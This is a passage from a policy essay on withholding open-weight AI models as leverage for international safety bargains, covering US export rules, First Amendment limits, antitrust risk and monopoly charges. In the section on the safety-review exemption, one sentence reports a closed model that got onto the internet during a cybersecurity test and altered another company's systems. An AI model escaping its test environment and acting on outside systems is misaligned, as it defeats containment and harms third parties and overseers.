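Dennis and colleagues warn that benefit-sharing could become a means of coercion. In one of their examples, leading states place new controls on technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offer to relax the controls in return for agreements that mainly protect their own lead. Holding back open models mainly to gain leverage would closely fit this description.

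In the earlier numerical example, the state was 5 better off after the open release than under the bargain. Restraint that prevented the release would therefore leave it 5 worse off, even though it would join willingly. It would gain overall only if it valued the extra safety from other countries' compliance at more than 5.

Many governments might not value it that highly. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, reports on a June 2026 workshop held with the Carnegie Endowment. According to the memo, debates about AI sovereignty in many middle powers and emerging economies centre on economic dependence and political subordination, while cyberattacks, biological threats and rogue AI systems often seem remote. It suggests that this could change as models capable of serious harm across borders become widely available.

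Dennis and colleagues also describe coercion that develops later, when a country has come to rely on a foreign model for its public services and is told to change its policies or lose access. When the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model in 2026, the main reaction abroad, according to the Stanford memo, was concern about an American "kill switch". Nobody can coerce a country by cutting off a model it has already downloaded, although the developer can stop publishing better versions and leave users with one that slowly becomes outdated.

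The record of benefit-sharing in other fields gives developing countries reason for caution. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) note that countries that supply genetic material for research usually fail to receive the resulting benefits, such as products for use in a pandemic. They expect AI benefit-sharing to strengthen the United States and China unless other countries gain more influence over its terms. But they suggest that a country such as India could use the size of its market to demand access to leading systems and to what it would need to build its own. Brazil's technology ambassador similarly argued in Geneva that developing countries should negotiate case by case for "concrete trade-offs". The coercion objection is thus strongest where the provider has removed the alternatives and the recipient has nothing to bargain with.

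### What a gift can obtain in return

Even if open release is the fairer way to share AI, it does not oblige recipients to accept any safety duties. This is not a failure for someone whose only aim is development, but it matters to someone who wants AI's benefits and risks managed together. There are three reasons to think that open release might still help.

The first is goodwill. Dennis and colleagues think that broader access to AI's benefits could increase support for the governance rules that leading states favour. This is plausible, but they offer no evidence that open models have had this effect. Any goodwill may also go to China, which would not help an American-led bargain. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a difficult choice for many countries between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese ones. The Tony Blair Institute reported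 in February 2026 that Chinese models accounted for 50 to 60 per cent of recent adoption of new open models, compared with 25 to 30 per cent for American ones.

Open models may also spread common standards. The institute notes that a country that builds on a particular model often adopts the surrounding software and standards, and sometimes regulations too. Developers could use this influence to distribute shared safety tests. But using compatible software does not commit anyone to safe conduct, and a user who has the weights can ignore the tests or remove the safeguards. The South Centre wants AI rules to work together across borders without being uniform, so that each country can still make its own.

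The most persuasive reply is that countries with good open models have less reason to build rival systems. The Tony Blair Institute advises governments against spending scarce money on building national language models from scratch, and Ukraine's use of Gemma shows that a country can use an open model instead. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance likewise suggests that competitive open models could lower the stakes of the frontier race for many countries. This could reduce the number of new developers without a treaty. However, most of these countries were unlikely to reach the frontier anyway, none would have promised to stay out of the race, and a few might use open weights as a head start.

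A provider could also release some models openly and trade access to others. The Stanford memo suggests that countries may use open models for most purposes and still want assured access to frontier systems for a few demanding tasks. The United States could offer that access in return for safety and security commitments while developers continued to publish less capable models. Developers would have to withhold only their most capable models, and the arrangement would work only if the best hosted models remained clearly better for those tasks. Recipients would also have to trust American assurances, which the memo describes as a major obstacle. The arrangement looks most viable for countries that have something the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. Countries without such assets might get only the published models.

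## The United States policy of promoting open models

Most of the proposed bargains rely on the United States to supply access, so a promise to withhold strong models would have to come mainly from American companies and their government. So far the government has left developers free to release open models. The Biden administration exempted open-weight models from controls it placed on closed ones, and the Trump administration has promoted the open ones.

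### The diffusion rule and its exemptions

In 2023 President Biden ordered the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, to study powerful models with widely available weights. NTIA published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. The agency found too little evidence to justify restricting such models, and advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

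The Commerce Department took a similar line in January 2025, in the last days of Biden's term, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which became known as the AI diffusion rule. The rule limited exports of AI chips and added a control on model weights. A company would need a licence to send a closed model's weights abroad if training had taken more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and officials would refuse by default for most countries. The rule exempted organisations headquartered in the United States or in 18 partners, such as Japan and Germany. It placed no new limits on hosted access, so foreign customers could keep using the same models through a developer's servers.

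Published weights needed no licence, no matter how powerful the model was. The bureau judged that "for now" the benefits of publication outweighed the risks. For example, small companies had built translation tools on open models, and independent researchers could study the models for dangers. The bureau also knew of no open model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

Closed models were exempt too if they were weaker than the best published one. The bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to divert a closed model when a better one was free to download. In effect:

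*licence threshold = 10<sup>26</sup> operations or N, whichever is larger*

Here *N* is the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one, judged by a set of widely used benchmarks. The bureau assessed that *N* was below 10<sup>26</sup> in January 2025, so this exemption had no effect at first. If a developer had then published a model as capable as one that takes 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, the threshold would have tripled, and companies could have exported every closed model below it without a licence. The control would therefore have loosened as open models improved, and a Chinese release would have loosened it as much as an American one.

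The bureau was dealing with theft and smuggling, but its reasoning also applies to an access bargain. Just as a thief has no reason to steal a model that is freely available, a government has no reason to accept inspections in return for access to one.

The rule would also have discouraged selective sharing. An American company would have needed a licence to give the weights of an advanced closed model to a ministry in Nairobi, and officials would have refused it by default. The company could have published the same weights openly without a licence. A bargain that sends weights over secure channels to approved recipients, as Belfield suggests, would need rules that favour selective sharing over open publication.

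Companies never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, because the Trump administration announced two days before the 15 May 2025 deadline that it would not enforce it. Congress's audit office confirmed in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect, in GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The Commerce Department formally repealed it in November 2026, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026).

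### Free models and conditional exports

The Trump administration set out its own policy in *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. It said the country needed leading open models "founded on American values", and that such models could become global standards in business and research. It let each developer choose whether to release its models openly, but promised to create a supportive environment for open models.

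In the same plan, the administration committed to exporting a full package of American hardware, models, software, applications and standards "to all countries willing to join America's AI alliance" (quoted in Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*, 2026). An executive order that month created a programme in which groups of companies propose such packages and federal agencies help finance them.

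A country that stays outside the alliance can still download any published American model for free, but the US government places tighter controls on the hardware for running it. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt.

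This combination makes sense if the United States wants to bargain mainly with chips, as in the MIRI treaty, but it fits poorly with a bargain that offers mainly access to models.

The government has also begun to sponsor open models. In May 2026 the Department of Energy chose Reflection AI, an American open-weight developer, to supply models to its national laboratories, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026). In August the Department of Energy (2026) launched an initiative to produce open-weight models for scientific research, in fields from fusion to biology. The department is developing the first, Genesis-Science-1, with Arcee.

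Argonne National Laboratory's *Why open weights matter for scientific institutions* explains that a scientific laboratory may need to run a model on its own machines, keep one version for years, adapt it to a specialised field and avoid permanent dependence on an outside API. Ukraine's digital minister gave much the same reasons for building on Gemma. If American negotiators offered other governments hosted access instead of weights, they would have to explain why those governments should accept a dependence that American laboratories want to avoid.

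### The exemption from safety review

In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration set up a voluntary safety review of new frontier models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reports that the administration exempted open-weight models made by American companies and had no plans to publish the review's framework. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, understands the exemption to cover Chinese open models as well.

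MacCarthy, who teaches at Georgetown University, attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. The campaign set out to stop export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, which some officials had suggested in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. MacCarthy agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but does not think this means open models should escape review.

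MacCarthy gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that it would be odd to exempt the newer model from testing because more people will be able to obtain it.

The usual defence of the exemption is that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless, because users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that users can also defeat a closed model's safeguards, through fine-tuning or distillation. Like Gomes's argument, this reply overlooks the host's ability to close its fine-tuning service. Even so, the defence supports changing the review rather than exempting open models from it. Reviewers could test an open model with its safeguards removed and ask whether it should be available for anyone to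 download in that state.

Any promise to withhold models above a threshold would need a review of that kind, because somebody has to measure what a model can do before it is released. If the government reviews only closed models, it collects the least information about open models, which it could never recall after release.

MacCarthy also argues that exempting open models from safety rules gives up a chance to bargain with China. If the United States required every model, open or closed, foreign or domestic, to meet its safety rules before entering the American market, Chinese developers would have an incentive to comply. This would be a different kind of access bargain, in which the reward is access to customers, and a free download would do little to weaken it.

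### The strategic case for American open models

Supporters of the policy argue that if American developers stopped releasing open models, other countries would turn to Chinese ones. Chinese models already account for a larger share of recent adoption of new open models than American ones do. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States cannot win these users back with closed models alone, because open models are often cheaper and give users more control. On this view, a ministry that cannot get American weights will download Chinese weights rather than settle for an American API, and the United States will have given up influence without reducing the supply of open models.

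The influence could be lasting. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares China's approach with Huawei's earlier expansion in telecoms, arguing that China gives away the weights, sells the technology around them and benefits when other countries come to depend on it. American open models would give those countries an alternative and help to spread American technical standards. Schiffer (2026), in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. If so, the United States has to compete for users and cannot rely on holding back its rivals.

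Hedlin also argues that the United States is well placed to develop open models that lack dangerous abilities or have safeguards that users cannot easily remove, because it has a strong AI safety research community and an estimated three quarters of the world's computing capacity. It could spread these methods through its own releases and share them with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

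Hedlin's last argument, and the one most relevant to an access bargain, is that promoting open models could be a step towards negotiating limits on them. If the United States proposed limits while having no strong open models of its own, China could reasonably suspect an attempt to cripple its industry. If both countries published strong models, both would give something up by accepting limits, and their commitments would be easier to compare.

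To build up the American side, Hedlin makes three proposals:

- The government would commit tens of billions of dollars in advance to developers whose open models met set standards for performance and safety, and would pay only on delivery.
- Federal agencies that benefit most from running and adapting their own models would prefer secure American open models to closed ones.
- Leading closed developers would sell open developers the right to train on their models' outputs, which would make distillation legal and direct.

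### Replies to the strategic case

Adoption alone gives the United States little power over adopters. A company in Jakarta can run an American open model on Chinese hardware, and the American developer cannot cut it off. Sharma's account suggests that China gains influence mainly from what it sells alongside the weights. The United States might gain similar influence from chips, cloud services and technical support while publishing only moderately capable models.

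The safety argument depends on safeguards that users cannot easily remove, and no reliable ones exist yet. Even if American researchers developed such safeguards, they would protect the world only if other developers adopted them. A criminal would choose an unprotected Chinese model over a well-protected American one of equal ability. American safety methods could still help if they were cheap enough for Chinese developers to use voluntarily, or if both governments required them.

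Two of Hedlin's proposals, payments for performance and licensed distillation, would also make an access bargain harder to sell because they would bring open models closer to the frontier. The United States would then be spending public money to improve a free substitute for the access it wanted to trade.

A country bargains more credibly when it has something to give up, but a subsidised industry acquires investors, customers and lobbyists who will resist giving it up. The campaign of 2026 seems to have influenced the review even before any programme on the scale Hedlin proposes existed. Arms control has the same difficulty, because weapons built as bargaining chips also acquire defenders.

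### Where promotion and restraint could both hold

The two policies are compatible for some models. In the earlier example, where access was worth 100 to the state and the obligations were a burden of 20, the state would still be willing to sign if the United States released an open model worth 70.

Promotion needs American open models to be at least as good as the Chinese ones they are meant to replace. So a release limit that serves both policies must satisfy:

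*best foreign open model ≤ American release limit < value of access − cost of obligations*

If the best Chinese open model is worth 60, American developers can publish anything from 60 up to just under 80. They would offer a better open model than China does without breaking the bargain. If the Chinese model is worth 75, the range narrows to between 75 and 80, and a small error in measuring a new model could lead developers to release one above the limit.

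If the Chinese model is worth 85, no limit serves both aims. The bargain has failed whatever American developers do, and holding back an American model worth 85 would only give up users. This situation presents the strongest strategic case for promotion and the weakest case for American restraint to preserve leverage. Harmful abilities that the American model has and the Chinese one lacks can still justify restraint.

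The range also depends on the bargain's obligations and the value of access. If the obligations reduce the bargain's value by 30 instead of 20, the ceiling falls to 70. If the provider's hosted model improves and access becomes worth 120, the ceiling rises by 20. A fixed limit would soon be too strict to promote open models or too loose to sustain the bargain, so the United States would have to keep adjusting it as its own closed models and foreign open models improved.

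A safety limit might differ from the bargain's limit. If models worth 65 could help someone build a biological weapon, the government would want to stop publication at that level, even though the bargain could hold with releases up to 80. The stricter limit would have to apply. If the best Chinese open model were worth more than 65, American developers could not offer an equally capable alternative without accepting the risk.

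The diffusion rule decided which closed models to control by comparing them with the best published model. The government could adapt this comparison into a restraint rule that allowed American developers to publish models that matched the best foreign open model but did not go far beyond it. Each new Chinese release would raise the limit, so American developers would never have to fall behind. The bargain would then last only as long as Chinese developers stayed well short of the best hosted models.

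### Whether other states would believe the promise

The government's record gives other states reason to be sceptical. It issued the diffusion rule in January 2025, stopped enforcing it in May and repealed it the following year. A state asked to accept safety duties for ten years could expect at least two more presidential elections in that time. The administration's stated policy also lets developers decide whether to publish their models, and the one review process that might have caught a dangerous release reportedly excludes open models.

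However, a promise not to release open models would require little change from most leading American developers at present. They have traditionally kept their weights private and sold access through APIs (Vagle 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*). But, like OpenAI's cap on investors' returns, the promise might not last once keeping it became expensive, for instance because a Chinese release was drawing away customers.

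Promoting open models need not make the promise less believable if both are part of a single policy. A government that published a release limit, tested open models against it and approved most of them would give open developers a reason to support the system. Other states could also check the government's record to see whether it had ever refused a release, and they would learn more from that than from a general statement that it takes the risks seriously.

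### What export law can reach

The main existing power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports. The department can act quickly because the law lets it issue such rules without first seeking public comment. It can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did in June 2026 for foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. But it can drop a requirement within a week, just as it can impose one, so other states would want a more durable commitment.

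The largest obstacle is that export regulations generally do not cover published software and technology, and the diffusion rule followed that practice. To restrain open release, the department would have to treat publishing certain weights as an export, since foreigners could download them. It did something comparable when it kept some published encryption code within its rules, though by 2000 it had reduced the requirement largely to notifying the government.

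The control would also have to work before publication. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that such controls can still reduce the risk if they apply at the right chokepoints. But Sherman (2026) writes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that controls on software and data have fared far worse than controls on physical goods.

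MacCarthy thinks that enforcement after publication would still have some effect. Most people get open models from sites such as Hugging Face and run them on cloud services owned by companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. A banned model would still circulate illegally, but ordinary businesses would not use it. This could matter for an access bargain, because a foreign ministry is unlikely to run its public services on an illegal copy. However, a foreign government could lawfully host the weights itself, and an American ban would barely affect one with its own data centre.

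The United States has less power over foreign developers. The diffusion rule claimed authority over some closed models trained abroad because the chips used to train them were products of American technology. The department could in theory make the same claim about an open Chinese model trained on Nvidia chips. It could then penalise companies that dealt with the developer, but it could not remove the model from servers in China.

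The legal basis for a restriction also depends on its purpose. Under the 2018 Act, controls should focus on technology that could pose a serious threat to national security. That describes a model that helps with cyberattacks, but not one withheld only because it is too useful for translation and tutoring to give away. The Act also allows controls that significantly further American foreign policy or fulfil the country's declared international obligations. A signed agreement would therefore strengthen the legal basis for withholding a model because of its usefulness, but the government might need that basis before it could persuade anyone to sign.

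### The First Amendment and Congress

Even a clearly authorised control might violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, rules that require permission before someone may speak. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code was speech and that requiring a licence to export it was an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but never decided it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another federal appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

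It is unclear whether the same protection extends to weights. Programmers write and read source code to exchange ideas. Weights are billions of numbers produced by training, and no one can read them as text, so they look more like a machine part. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and a court might regard that as communicating a scientific result. Vagle considers the question open but still recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. In other licensing cases, courts have looked for clear criteria, quick decisions and prompt access to a judge.

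If weights are speech, whether the government may restrict their release depends heavily on its reason. Preventing a biological attack is the sort of interest that can justify a narrow restriction, but it would be very hard to defend keeping a harmless publication scarce so that diplomats can trade access to it. Senate ratification, which Justen suggests, would make a commitment more durable but would not solve this problem, because a treaty cannot override the Constitution.

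Congress could at least provide clearer authority. By December 2026 its members had put forward three main proposals, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which the newsletter Transformer describes in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None has become law. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. If that requirement covered published weights, the law would restrict open releases, and the approval standard would determine which models could be published. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which could deter them from publishing models they could not later correct. All three proposals target dangerous models, so even a strong version would do little to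 help the government withhold a safe model for leverage.

The government could also limit open models through the money it spends promoting them. Hedlin's advance commitment could pay for open models only up to a stated level of ability. Developers that struggle to raise capital would then have good reason to stay below the limit, and the government wouldn't have to forbid anyone to publish. If weights count as speech, a court might object to a condition on the payments that also covered models the government had not paid for. The payments would also have little influence on Meta, which can afford to train its own models and give them away.

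## The charge that restraint protects a monopoly

When Meta gives away a model, it takes customers from companies that sell hosted access to their own models. Those companies would gain if such releases stopped, so critics distrust their safety arguments against open releases. "Monopoly" is imprecise, because several companies sell leading hosted models, but a small group of sellers can also profit when a free competitor disappears.

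Critics may mean that the companies are using safety as a pretext. They may mean that restraint would make customers pay more and newcomers struggle. Or they may mean that other governments will reject a bargain that seems designed to protect American companies. These claims need separate answers, because sincere executives can support a rule that raises prices, and other governments can see a rule as self-serving even if it hardly affects prices.

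### The exchange of July 2026

The fullest public argument about this charge followed the release of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the Trump administration considered responses such as sanctions on Chinese labs accused of distilling American models.

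On Friday 24 July 2026, a group of companies led by Nvidia published an open letter against restrictions on open-weight models. Palantir and Meta were among the first to sign, as Chow (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend. The list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) also includes Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic was the only frontier lab to decline, although Google and OpenAI also depend on selling closed models, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* points out.

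The signatories argued that open weights let a business run cheap, specialised models for ordinary tasks and pay frontier prices only for the hardest ones. They expected open models to increase competition among developers and among suppliers of chips, cloud services and applications. Customers who held the weights would be less likely to be locked in to one provider.

They conceded that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they thought defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They wanted the government to fund computing for start-ups and address unlawful distillation with targeted rules.

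Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on the company's website on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese models. Amodei thought such a ban would do little for security, because it would not bind hostile governments or criminals. He acknowledged that it would protect American AI companies from competition, but denied ever having that goal.

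Amodei accepted that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases", and that targeted rules are the right response to unlawful distillation. But he rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, an attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence could take years to develop. Amodei called for tighter chip controls, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. This is a weaker demand than asking developers to stop releasing open models, since they could still publish any model that passed the tests.

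David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, had already accused Anthropic of not wanting competition, as *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports. Sacks objected to treating Chinese open models as stolen goods, because American companies such as Cursor had built products on one of them. In August, Sacks called Amodei's strategy "regulatory capture", by which he meant that Anthropic was using fear of AI to obtain rules that only it could easily meet. Kahn (2026) replies in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* that restaurants and carmakers still compete under safety rules, though Kahn accepts that large companies probably find compliance easier.

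In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. The accusation has some merit because distillation is one of the cheapest ways to make a good open model. However, neither chip controls nor a crackdown on unlawful distillation would stop an American developer from publishing a model it had trained itself.

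### What the motives prove

Anthropic has a commercial interest in restraint, but its opponents have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells chips for running open models, cloud companies rent those chips out, and start-ups want good models for free. Dismissing Anthropic's warnings because of its financial interest would mean dismissing the letter for the same reason.

The signatures of Google and OpenAI are evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that sellers of closed models want to ban their free competitors. But signing required little of them. They joined only after their absence had made the news, and the letter did not commit anyone to publish a model. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) describes a growing consensus among developers to publish weaker models and keep the best ones closed. OpenAI, for example, released its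 open model GPT-OSS two days before the stronger, closed GPT-5. Such a company can sincerely oppose a ban on open models and still gain from a capability threshold set above its own open models but below a competitor's next release.

Amodei's defence is that Anthropic designs its proposals to burden the leading companies and help smaller ones. In an August post on X, Amodei noted that a California safety law Anthropic supported exempts companies below $500 million, and that a slowdown limited to the very best models would let others catch up. Restraint on open releases, by contrast, would let developers of the leading hosted models keep improving them, while stopping challengers from giving their models away once they came close to matching the leaders. An exemption for small companies would also do little for those that build on open models from large developers.

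A company's motive matters most when the public has to take its word, for instance about dangerous abilities it has found in an unreleased model, and much less when outsiders can check its claims. For example, the earlier finding that users can easily remove an open model's safeguards came from the UK AI Security Institute, which does not sell models.

Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere but argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that his proposals for slowing AI development all benefit Anthropic. If Karpf is right, proving Amodei's sincerity would not answer the more important objection, which is about the proposals' effects.

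### Prices and entry

A customer will pay for hosted access only if it gains at least as much as it would from the best free model. So for a single seller:

*highest price = value of hosted access − value of best free model*

The value of the free model is what remains after paying for the computing to run it.

Suppose hosted access is worth $100,000 a year to a company and the best open model is worth $85,000. The seller can charge at most $15,000. If developers had agreed not to publish that model, and the next best open model was worth $60,000, the seller could charge up to $40,000. A company that bought hosted access either way could pay the seller $25,000 more.

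A small clinic might lose without anyone gaining. Suppose hosted access is worth $30,000 to it, the newer open model $24,000 and the older one $16,000. With hosted access at $15,000, the clinic would choose the newer open model. With that model withheld and hosted access at $40,000, it would settle for the older one, losing $8,000 in value that nobody else would receive. The seller could avoid this by offering small customers a lower price, but it would have no duty to.

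These increases are upper limits. If several companies sold equally good hosted models, competition would push prices towards the cost of running them, even without an open model. The real market has a few sellers with somewhat different products, so the increase would probably be smaller than in the example. Axios reported that business customers were still paying premium prices for Anthropic's models in late July 2026, which suggests open models did not yet limit prices much at the top of the market. But Kimi K3 was still new, and many customers had not had time to switch.

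A developer that can't release a model openly can still sell access to it. If Meta kept its next model closed and offered it through an API, customers would lose a free option but gain another seller. Users could also keep the models they had already downloaded, so they would lose little at first and more as those models fell further behind.

The effect on new companies could be larger, because many of them build on open models. According to AI Frontiers, by August 2025 developers had shared more than 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) reports that Harry Godfrey, who runs the Little Tech Association, said a ban on open models would be an existential threat to hundreds of companies. Restraint would be milder than a ban, since weaker open models would stay available. But a start-up that needed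 a stronger model would have to train its own at great expense or rent one from a company that might also compete with its product.

Restraint would not cause all of this loss. AI Frontiers acknowledges that only a few rich companies may be able to build open models at the frontier, and that these companies may stop giving them away. Amodei adds that open weights leave AI concentrated, because they move some of the power to whoever owns the most chips.

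The monopoly charge is strongest when restraint works. If Chinese developers kept publishing strong models, American companies could not raise their prices much, but the access bargain would gain little leverage either. The gap between hosted access and the best free model lets a company charge more and also gives a state a reason to join. In the earlier example, with the newer open model withheld, joining left the state 20 better off if access was free, so the state would refuse to join if the company charged more than 20. Restraint without a limit on prices could therefore enrich the company and still fail to secure the bargain.

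### When competitors agree not to release

Any developer can decide alone to keep its weights private, but competitors who agree to do so together take a legal risk. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) explains that courts condemn some kinds outright, including direct limits on prices or output. Courts judge most others by whether they harm competition more than they help it, a test called the "rule of reason".

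An agreement among leading developers not to publish strong models would closely resemble an agreement to limit output, and safety would be a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had barred engineers from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the antitrust laws. Companies can defend an agreement by showing that it promotes competition, but not by arguing that competition itself is unsafe.

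Four consumers have already sued over a related agreement. In September 2026, Amodei urged developers to slow down together and said some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would not wait for one. On 18 September, the consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They argue that Congress had granted no exemption and no agency had compelled the companies to act. They also claim that a slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

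A joint promise not to publish open models could be even easier to attack, because plaintiffs could name a free product the agreement kept off the market and show that the defendants sold paid alternatives.

Legal experts are less worried about other kinds of cooperation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even useful joint safety research. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance, such as letters in which the Justice Department states whether it would challenge a plan. Such guidance could reassure companies that want to develop common tests. It would help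 less with a joint promise to withhold models, because a letter does not stop private parties from suing.

European Union law is broadly similar but leaves more room for public benefits. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit production or technical development. It exempts an agreement that brings improvements, gives consumers a fair share of the benefits, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place.

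In 1999 the European Commission approved an agreement among washing-machine makers to stop producing and importing their least efficient machines, partly because buyers would save on electricity. In 2021 it fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers that withheld a model because it could help someone make a biological weapon might try to rely on the washing-machine decision, although much of the benefit in that case went to the buyers themselves. Developers that withheld a harmless model for diplomatic leverage would find it much harder to show that consumers gained anything.

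If an American statute required every developer to withhold certain models, the companies would be obeying the law and would need no agreement with each other. Informal encouragement from officials does not shield companies from antitrust liability, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence from oil companies in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940). In the EU too, companies can escape liability if national law compels their conduct, but not if it merely encourages it. American companies may also lobby together for a mandate, since antitrust law generally protects joint requests to the government.

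The political obstacle may be larger. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration later called the exemption request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Critics of corporate concentration were equally hostile. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. A mandate would settle the antitrust problem but not the economic one. It could even make higher prices last longer, because no company could choose to release open models.

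### The complaint against the Nuclear Suppliers Group

Developing countries have long made a similar complaint about nuclear exports. Seven supplier countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The group now has 48 members. Since 1992, their common export guidelines have generally required a buyer without nuclear weapons to put all its nuclear activities under international safeguards.

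Critics call the group a cartel because a limited number of suppliers decide by consensus what everyone else may buy. The Non-Aligned Movement, which represents most developing countries, has repeatedly objected to undue restrictions on peaceful nuclear exports and asked for control arrangements that are transparent and open to all states. Article IV of the NPT promised these countries help with peaceful nuclear energy, but they had no vote on the conditions the suppliers added.

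Unlike a cartel, the group does not set prices, and its members compete for customers. When the United Arab Emirates wanted nuclear power stations, it considered French, American-Japanese and South Korean bids before choosing the South Koreans in 2009. The complaint is more convincing for uranium enrichment, which can produce reactor fuel or material for bombs. The guidelines tightly restrict exports of enrichment technology for genuine security reasons, but this also means that countries that already sell enriched uranium face fewer new competitors.

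Open-release restraint would resemble the enrichment rules more than the reactor trade, because the companies with the strongest models would keep selling access while the rule stopped others from giving away a substitute. Exceptions can also damage trust. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India, which had never joined the NPT, after the United States lobbied for the change. States that had accepted the full conditions could reasonably ask what they had gained. States in an AI agreement could ask the same if the United States enforced a release limit against foreign developers but excused its own.

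The group did become less exclusive as Argentina, South Africa, Brazil and China joined. An AI agreement could give recipient countries a role in setting the rules from the start.

### Limiting the companies' gains

The most direct remedy is a guaranteed price. Regulators could try to hold the price of hosted access near what it would be if the withheld model were free ($15,000 in the company example). But nobody would observe that price once developers stopped publishing their models. A cap based on the cost of running the model would be easier to calculate, but a company could respond by offering a slower or weaker version, so the guarantee would have to cover quality as well as price.

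Governments would also have to set the cap or negotiate it with each company separately. If competing developers agreed on a maximum price among themselves, they would again risk breaking antitrust law. The Supreme Court held in *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982) that an agreement among competing doctors on maximum fees was illegal.

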